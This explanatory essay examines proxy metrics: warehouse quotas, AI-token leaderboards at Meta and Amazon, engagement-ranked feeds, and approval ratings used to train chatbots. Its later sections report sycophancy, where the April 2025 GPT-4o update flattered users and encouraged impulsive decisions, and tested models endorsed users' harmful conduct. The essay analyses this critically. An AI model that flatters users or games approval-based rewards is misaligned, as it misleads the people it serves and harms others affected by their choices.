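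In 2024 California fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses, not for setting dangerous ones. The fine was $100 for each of 59,017 violations, according to 404 Media. It equals about an hour and a half of Amazon's profit in 2023. Amazon argued that it needed no written quotas because it evaluated workers against their peers. The labour commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* reports that one worker received a written warning for falling one point short of a target she had never been told about. SHRM reports that Amazon has appealed.

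A strict disclosure rule could still push Amazon towards a fixed quota, because it can't tell workers in advance what pace will keep them out of next week's slowest 5 per cent. Workers could then ease off once they reached the quota, instead of having to stay faster than somebody else. Amazon could set the quota too high, so the ban on quotas that prevent breaks or safe work also matters. That ban is harder to enforce because a regulator has to show how a given pace affects workers, which Washington's regulator failed to do.

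On 3 November 2026 New York's labour department told unions and other groups that it had opened an investigation, under the state's own law, into an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. In *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, Irizarry Aponte quotes a worker there whose supervisors asked for 150 items an hour while managers privately called 250 the "new normal". Amazon says it complies with the law and uses no fixed quotas. The maximum penalty is $3,000 for each repeat violation.

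The United States still has no federal standard for ergonomic safety. In May 2024, Senator Edward J. Markey introduced a bill that would ban dangerous quotas and require disclosure nationwide (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2024). He introduced it again that September with Republican support. The European Commission plans to publish a proposal on 15 December 2026 that will cover the management of workers by algorithm.

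## Work: counting AI tokens

In early 2026 several technology companies, including Amazon, began ranking office staff by the number of AI tokens they used. Token use is an input that staff can inflate very easily, whereas warehouse workers can do little to inflate the output that Amazon's scanners count. A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimates that a token is about four characters long and that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens.

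AI companies increasingly charge by the token, so employers can see how many each person uses. Asking a chatbot questions uses few tokens, but an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by itself, can use millions because it typically rereads files and its own earlier work. People in Silicon Valley called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing", and some managers took a high count as a sign of productivity.

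### Meta's leaderboard

A Meta employee built the best-known ranking without being asked. Called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models, it covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250. In 30 days the staff used over 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, an average of roughly one novel's length every second, which only a large number of agents running unattended could do.

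Munis reports that some employees left agents working for hours to raise their token totals. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz, who writes *The Pulse*, that many colleagues were running an internal agent with little or no result, and that people near the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. One blamed careless AI-written code for some of the company's outages. The engineers were few and anonymous, but they had some basis for their claims because colleagues could read one another's prompts.

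Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Munis calculates that at $5 per million tokens, the top user alone could have cost more than $1.4 million. At the same rate, the whole company's usage for the month would have cost about $300 million. Orosz estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and thinks the total could exceed $100 million even after discounts. These estimates include useful work as well as padding, and don't separate the two.

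The news site The Information revealed the leaderboard on 6 April, and it was gone within two days. The closing notice said that the leaderboard had been meant as fun and was closing because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had decided to close it and that the company had not asked for this. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) gives a different reason, that Meta was worried about rewarding consumption instead of meaningful results.

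The ranking was unofficial, but Meta's managers had given staff reasons to take it seriously. The head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of more than 200 per cent. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. He said this spending should continue with "no limit".

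Later in April, according to The State of AI, Bosworth told staff not to use AI tools just for the sake of using them. In June Meta sent about 6,000 employees a memo announcing curbs on token use, "just weeks" after pushing them to adopt the tools, according to The Information. In the memo, Meta warned that internal use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. Meta plans to introduce token budgets from 2027. Budgets should stop employees from padding their token use, but measuring spending can also lead engineers to avoid AI where it would have paid for itself.

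One long-serving engineer offered Orosz another explanation, that Meta wanted records of people working with AI so that it could train its own coding model. If that is right, heavy use was nearly the goal itself. This is speculation, though, and records of pointless work would probably make poor training data.

### Amazon's target and its rankings

At Amazon the pressure came partly from management. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the company wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. A developer can meet a weekly target by using AI once for something useful, but a leaderboard rewards developers for using more tokens than their colleagues.

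Staff told the newspaper that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had said that the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers looked at them anyway. The company then restricted each person's figures to that person and their manager, according to NeuronFeed. This did not address the employees' concern, because managers could still see the figures.

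A group of employees had also built a ranking called KiroRank, after Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) explains that people could earn badges beside their names in the staff directory. One employee admitted cheating after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, the employee said workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs.

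Amazon closed KiroRank in the late spring. It announced that the ranking had achieved its aim of making people aware of the tools, but employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and expense. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, largely confirmed their suspicions, telling staff that the ranking had begun with good intentions but had cost Amazon extra money because people inflated their use. The reports do not include a figure for the cost. In a press statement, Amazon called KiroRank a test version that it had never formally approved.

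### Padding by people who didn't want to win

Some of the padding was defensive. A software engineer at Microsoft, fairly new and worried about keeping the job, told Orosz how they avoided a low token count. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking up the answers. The engineer also had AI build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use, and gave agents work that would have been much faster to do by hand.

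Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another, and let them look up what anyone else had spent. Many checked their colleagues' figures and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising, as the expected pace can in a warehouse that compares workers with one another. Unlike a warehouse packer, though, an engineer can keep up without working faster, just by typing another prompt.

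This is a pure case of adversarial Goodhart, and it probably became obvious within months rather than years because the metric was easy to game. The bills also helped expose the problem. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and in June it capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*. That doesn't show that Uber's staff were padding their token use, since useful work can also exceed a budget.

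### Why companies counted tokens

Companies that wanted their staff to learn unfamiliar tools had to overcome some reluctance. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought that Amazon's rankings sounded unhealthy, but he also said that most people won't change how they work without an incentive (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, found that about 30 per cent of developers trust AI's output only a little or not at all. Some of them presumably had good reasons, but developers who have never tried a tool can't easily judge whether to trust it.

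Before anyone ranked developers by token count, the count was a fair sign of who had adopted AI. A developer who used no tokens was certainly not using AI, and one who used a moderate number probably was. High counts were much less informative, because they could come from an ambitious project, an inefficient prompt or an agent stuck in a loop. The count was therefore a reasonable way to find people who needed training, but a poor way to choose between people who already used AI every day.

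Shopify, an e-commerce company, built what Orosz believes was the first token leaderboard, in 2025. Its head of engineering spoke to the heaviest users to find out what they were doing, which made inflating token use embarrassing as well as pointless. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and added automatic cut-offs for sudden spikes in spending, which caught runaway agents and exposed faults in its own systems. The head of engineering also found it more useful to ask whose tokens cost the most per token, because those developers tended to be doing deeper work. Shopify's account of its own success is not independent evidence, but it suggests that counting tokens can do less harm when someone checks what they were used for.

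*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) sets out DORA's view that the drawbacks of token leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. Conaway grants that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to experiment and can identify skilled users who could teach the others. The drawbacks Conaway lists are padded token counts, poorly reviewed code that is expensive to maintain later, stress, and developers who keep their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead.

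Most of these drawbacks are plausible, but Conaway relies mainly on press reports and essays for them, not on DORA's own data. The same is true of the claim that the teams with the biggest budgets often deliver only slightly more software for ten times the cost.

In a survey by LeadDev, which writes for engineering managers and developers, 58 per cent of respondents said that their organisation measured AI's impact by token use. 57 per cent called this ineffective at gauging real value, and only 19 per cent rated tokenmaxxing as effective. Ankit Jain, founder of the company The Hangar, told LeadDev that the mistake was letting "an onboarding metric be used for performance-management", rather than adopting the measure at all.

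### What to count instead

Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, wants employers to rank people by output. But software companies have always struggled to count output, and AI makes the usual counts even less reliable. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

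Jain recommends pairing every measure of activity with one of quality, and applying them to teams. He would track how often changes cause failures, how much time people spend reviewing each change, and how much AI-written code later needs rewriting. Conaway suggests adding the cost per accepted change. Such pairs discourage padding because pointless prompts raise the cost of each change and careless code raises the failure rate. A team could still improve all of these figures by splitting its work into many tiny, safe changes and avoiding anything difficult. The same trick could probably inflate "normalised deployments", Amazon's current measure, which is meant to show how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

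The better measure therefore depends on what the company wanted. If it wanted adoption, the share of developers who used AI for real work each week would have been enough, without a ranking, and the company could have stopped counting once most people had learned the tools. If it wanted productivity, paired team measures are better than tokens, but the company would still need an experiment to find out how much of any change AI caused.

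### Felt and measured speed

Companies can't rely on asking their staff how much AI helps, because people aren't good at judging it. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the tasks came from mature projects on which the developers had worked for five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

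Those tools are now very old, and METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI cut task times by 18 per cent for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

Becker and colleagues consider even these results unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held some tasks back from the trial for fear of having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person 20. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours with or without AI, and two that take two hours with it and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45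 per cent. If the developer held back the two long tasks, the measured saving would be zero. The researchers therefore think the true gain was probably larger than the one they measured.

In early 2026 METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about speed and value. The median answers, according to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), were that AI made people three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be right. A researcher may use AI to build in minutes a data display that would have taken a day by hand, but the display may add little value if the researcher wouldn't have bothered to make it without AI.

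Workers can also save time without putting it to any particular use. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 workers that Rogelberg describes, 42 per cent said that regular AI use saved them about a day a week. But two-thirds had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects.

METR tried to avoid self-reports but ran into a similar difficulty. A staff member had a language model read 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) reports time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, but the author treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

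The gap between self-reported productivity and estimated progress is widest at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that staff exaggerated sixfold. Training a model also takes computing power and time, which faster employees can't do much about. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with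 little effort.

The newest result, published on 30 November, comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that avoids both self-reports and held-back tasks. The pilot gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

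This compares two AI models, not work with and without AI, and it covers a single task on which progress is unusually easy to measure. Still, it makes the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to current tools, which very probably make developers faster than they would be without AI. The size of that gain remains uncertain, and people's sense of their own speed is still a bad way to estimate it.

### Value capture

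Everyone who padded a token count knew that using more tokens was not the same as doing more work. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about what happens when people stop noticing the difference. In a 2024 paper he described "value capture", in which a person or institution with rich, subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it take over their decisions. For example, someone might start counting steps to feel healthier and end up caring about the step count instead.

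In Nguyen's account, large organisations like numbers because they are portable. People who know nothing about the circumstances can read and compare them, since the numbers leave those circumstances out. A good engineer's idea of good work might include persuading a client not to build something, or spending an afternoon helping a colleague who is stuck, and that idea varies from team to team. An engineer who adopts the organisation's number as a personal standard takes on one designed for the convenience of distant managers, and gives up the chance to adjust the standard to the job. In *The Score*, a 2026 book for general readers, Nguyen contrasts this with games, where people also chase arbitrary points but can stop caring about them when the game ends.

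Meta's leaderboard ranked people only by the number of tokens they used. Gizmodo's *Cast Adrift, Meta Employees Have No Idea Who the 'Token Legend' Is* lists the titles "Token Legend", "Session Immortal", "Cache Wizard" and "Model Connoisseur". The last two sound like compliments to skill, because caching saves money by reusing text that a model has already processed, and a connoisseur chooses well. These titles described high token use as skill, which is very close to the substitution Nguyen describes.

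There is much less evidence that anybody's values changed. The Microsoft engineer knew that the documentation was quicker, and felt pushed to act against that judgement. The Amazon employee who automated prompts called maximising the count "the most fun I've had at work". That might be value capture, but it sounds more like somebody enjoying a game.

Executives are better candidates for capture. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year, but he did not explain why half the salary was the right amount. Nvidia also sells the chips that process those tokens, so self-interest could explain the remark just as well. Meta and Amazon turned against their rankings within months, which suggests that any capture was shallow, although they seem to have changed their minds largely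 because of another number, the size of the bill for tokens.

Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases, but denies that distortion alone is enough reason to reject a proxy. By definition, a proxy leaves out part of what people value, and it may still lead to better decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. He therefore uses the formal conditions described earlier to identify when maximising a proxy makes things worse. Shopify's early leaderboard supports his view. A token count is a crude measure of good engineering, but the leaderboard seems to have got people to try tools that many of them then found useful.

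Nguyen could reasonably reply, though, that Neth's preferred remedy of stopping when things get worse requires somebody who can still tell that they are. An engineer thoroughly captured by the token count would see it rise and think all was well. At Meta and Amazon, many engineers could still recognise wasted work, and some complained about it to reporters.

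## Feeds and chatbots: clicks and approval as measures of what pleases people

Engineers who padded their token counts knew what their employer was counting, whereas most people scrolling through a social media feed are not trying to raise a score. Their clicks are therefore often a better guide to what they like. But people also click on things they would not choose on reflection, and they can approve of advice that is bad for them or for somebody else.

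### How a feed ranks posts

A social media company wants its users to keep coming back and seeing adverts, and it may also want them to be happy. A program can't use either aim directly to decide which of a thousand posts to show one person first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that platforms therefore predict *engagement*, meaning any score based only on what users do from moment to moment, such as liking, commenting or watching to the end. The great advantage of this proxy is that the platform gets feedback on every post it shows.

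*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes how Facebook ranked posts. The system first collected the posts a user could see, usually more than a thousand. A fast, simple model cut these to about 500. Larger models then predicted how likely the user was to like each post, comment on it or respond in other ways. The system combined these predictions into one score per post and sorted the posts by score. A final pass added variety, so that users didn't get one video after another. Facebook also surveyed users about whether posts had been worth their time, and used the answers to adjust the scores.

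The predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5 per cent. Narayanan argues that the algorithms are still accurate in aggregate, and that they have most of their power at that level.

The results of ranking depend heavily on which action a platform counts. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised preview images became widespread. YouTube then switched to predicted watch time, which gives little weight to a click if the viewer leaves within seconds.

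### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried a more ambitious change of proxy in January 2018. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Later that month, Fortune (2018) reported that the change had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent, so the company was willing to let at least one popular measure drop. It also had a commercial reason to act, because users had been commenting, liking and resharing less.

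Facebook ranked posts by turning meaningful interaction into a number. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes how, using internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. A team built the first version in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and studied which responses led people to post more. A like scored 1 point, a reaction emoji or plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

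Narayanan's reconstruction of the ranking formula is roughly

$$\text{score} = a \sum_t w_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the predicted chance that the user will respond to the post in way $t$, $w_t$ is the number of points for that response, and $a$ is the closeness multiplier.

Suppose a cousin's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a substantial comment. With a multiplier of 1, it scores 1 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5. A provocative political post from a member of the same group has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a substantial comment. With a multiplier of 0.5, it scores 0.5 × (0.02 + 1.2) = 0.61 and ranks above the photo. The probabilities and the cousin's multiplier are invented. A comment earned 30 points whether it congratulated the author or insulted them.

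Most of Facebook's measures improved during 2018, including revenue, daily users and interactions between users. But an internal memo that November reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that other popular publishers had the same problem. In April 2019 another internal note recorded complaints from European political parties that the change had pushed them towards negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent.

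These documents are suggestive but not conclusive. Upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking, and parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone. Still, the parties' admission was unflattering to them, and their complaint fits the formula well. Facebook's spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", and that the company had tested several versions and kept refining the formula.

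In 2020 Facebook cut the points for a reshare from 30 to 1.5 and announced that the "angry" emoji would be worth nothing. According to Metz, staff discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects this helped divisive posts even more, since they reliably attract comments, but says nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents.

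Platforms evaluate such changes with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. These tests are good at detecting quick effects on individuals, but slow effects are harder to detect. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Effects on politics are harder still to detect, because a nastier election campaign reaches people in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

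In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train a model that recognised posts users considered "bad for the world". Pushing these posts down the feed worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook adopted a weaker version.

### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists call the preferences people show through their actions *revealed preferences*, and those they report when asked *stated preferences*. They have usually trusted actions more, because people have nothing at stake when they answer a survey and may give the answer that makes them look good. If someone asks for documentaries but watches prank videos every evening, perhaps they want pranks. Narayanan imagines suggesting to a Facebook engineer that the feed show more work-related posts during office hours. The engineer might reply, "But who are we to make that decision?" and argue that the algorithm will discover whatever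 people really want.

Critics answer that people often click on impulse. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, but few would ask for more crashes on their route. If the critics are right, a feed ranked by engagement should differ from one its users would choose deliberately.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

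The table shows the differences between the engagement-ranked tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
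| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

So the algorithm matched what people said they wanted very slightly better than a list of recent tweets did, except on politics, where it did worse. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of whether people wanted the political tweets they were getting.

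Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by taking each person's twenty or so tweets and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and the new feed was not significantly better for readers' feelings about their opponents.

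Asking people what they want does not fully fix the problem, because part of what they deliberately want is to hear less from people they disagree with. A variant that favoured the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets greatly reduced hostile content without tilting the feed towards the reader's own side. The researchers added the aim of reducing hostility themselves, as it was not reflected in the clicks or the survey answers.

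The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. With millions to choose from, a feed might find civil tweets from political opponents that people would be glad to read. The study also measured immediate reactions, but Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on political hostility.

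A newer study suggests that "revealed preference" is too simple a label, because different actions reveal different things. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts expressed values that correlated negatively with the user's own, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

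Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies did not, probably because people often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts, that could produce the pattern they found. They have not tested this mechanism directly, and only 149 participants contributed engagement data.

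The weights nonetheless weaken the imaginary engineer's claim to neutrality, because a platform that gives replies 27 times the weight of likes has chosen which of its users' preferences to follow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots measure approval more directly than feeds do, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on these ratings. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

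OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. It takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which each answer receives several scores, called reward signals. These measure, for example, whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

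OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a primary signal and a user-feedback signal, and a user has asked for an opinion on a bad business plan.

| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Total, 10% weight on feedback | Total, 40% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
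| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The primary signal always scores the candid answer higher. But once feedback has more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer has the higher total score, and training pushes the model towards flattery. As in the earlier experiments on reward models, the score would keep rising as the answers got worse.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer training data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment, and it has not described an experiment repeating the training without the thumbs data. It also thought memory made sycophancy worse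 in some cases.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through its standard test problems, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

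OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable A/B test results and its testers' vague unease, and it went with the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The choice was more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped for every tester's bad feeling would release very little. The bigger mistake was to treat the A/B test as an independent check. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so it shared the bias of the reward signal it was supposed to check. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were based on something other than approval.

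OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had been monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so feedback apparently helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. OpenAI has not said how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime.

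### Experiments on flattering advice

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case that lasted a few days. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues looked for milder sycophancy in ordinary models and measured its effects on people. They studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, which it can do even while disagreeing with what the user said. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but still flatters them.

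They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts:

- **General advice:** 3,027 open-ended questions about personal and social matters.
- **Reddit disputes:** 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases where the community had decided that they had.
- **Harmful actions:** 6,560 statements involving things like deception, irresponsibility and self-harm.

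The models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes and 47 per cent of the harmful cases. One Reddit user had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

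The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says that this figure combines general advice and the Reddit posts. But the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and no percentage increase can be calculated from zero, so the figure is probably an average gap in percentage points. If so, the difference is larger than it sounds. People endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of the general questions, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87 per cent, while a 48 per cent increase would put them at only 58. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero partly because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned, although they report similar results when other people did the judging.

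Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic model and half a critical one. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

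| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these changes were about one point and half a point on the scale. In the imagined disputes, making the reply warmer or more machine-like did not significantly affect them, and neither did telling people that it came from a human. Participants trusted advice labelled as human more, but advice labelled as AI influenced their judgement just as much. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

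In the live chat and the imagined disputes, people rated the sycophantic model's answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. These results support OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident, since users make much the same judgement when they press a thumbs-up button as when they rate quality. They also suggest that a company could lose users by making its chatbot more candid.

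Participants reported all these outcomes immediately after a single interaction. Nobody checked whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person in the dispute, in which 75 per cent of people given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given sycophantic advice. Intentions can fade within a day, but repeated flattery might have a larger effect than one conversation.

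The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results compare an AI that sides with the user to one that disapproves, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think that apologising was right in the imagined disputes. But some participants in the live chats were presumably in the right, and the critical chatbot may have given them the worse advice.

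### Are users entitled to the answers they like?

Defenders of approval as a measure can accept these findings and still disagree with the conclusions critics draw from them. Users know things that no panel of experts does, such as whether the code ran, the recipe suited their children, or an explanation made sense to them. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ignoring such ratings would make chatbots worse at most of what people use them for.

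If an adult wants encouragement before a difficult conversation, it is also not obvious why a company in San Francisco should have the authority to decide that they need criticism instead. A designer who tries to give users what they would want on reflection can easily end up giving them what the designer wants. The forum's verdicts in Cheng and colleagues' study came from strangers who had heard one side of the story and whose community had its own norms.

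This argument is persuasive about counting approval but less so about maximising it, partly because economists who trust people's choices normally assume that people know what they are choosing. Stanford reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical models as equally objective. Someone who knowingly asks for a pep talk gets what they want, but someone who asks for an impartial opinion may rate a sycophantic answer highly because they mistake it for one.

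Another is that the user is not the only person affected. A friend the user has quarrelled with cannot rate the chatbot's answer, and neither can a girlfriend whose partner has pretended for two years to be unemployed, as in one of the study's cases. A worry about paternalism is strongest when people bear the consequences of their own choices. It gives a company much less reason to help one person feel better about mistreating another.

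A candid chatbot does not override anybody either, because users can ignore its opinion, as people ignore friends, or ask for something gentler. OpenAI proposed a compromise along these lines after the incident. It said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit 500 million people, and it promised a choice of personalities. People who choose in advance how blunt a chatbot should be can state a preference about a kind of advice before they know whether it will favour them. That preference seems a better guide to what they want from an adviser than their reaction to hearing that they were wrong.

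### What developers changed, and how newer models score

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and could block a release over behaviour or personality problems even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction too. That last change should help with flattery only if people come to regret it.

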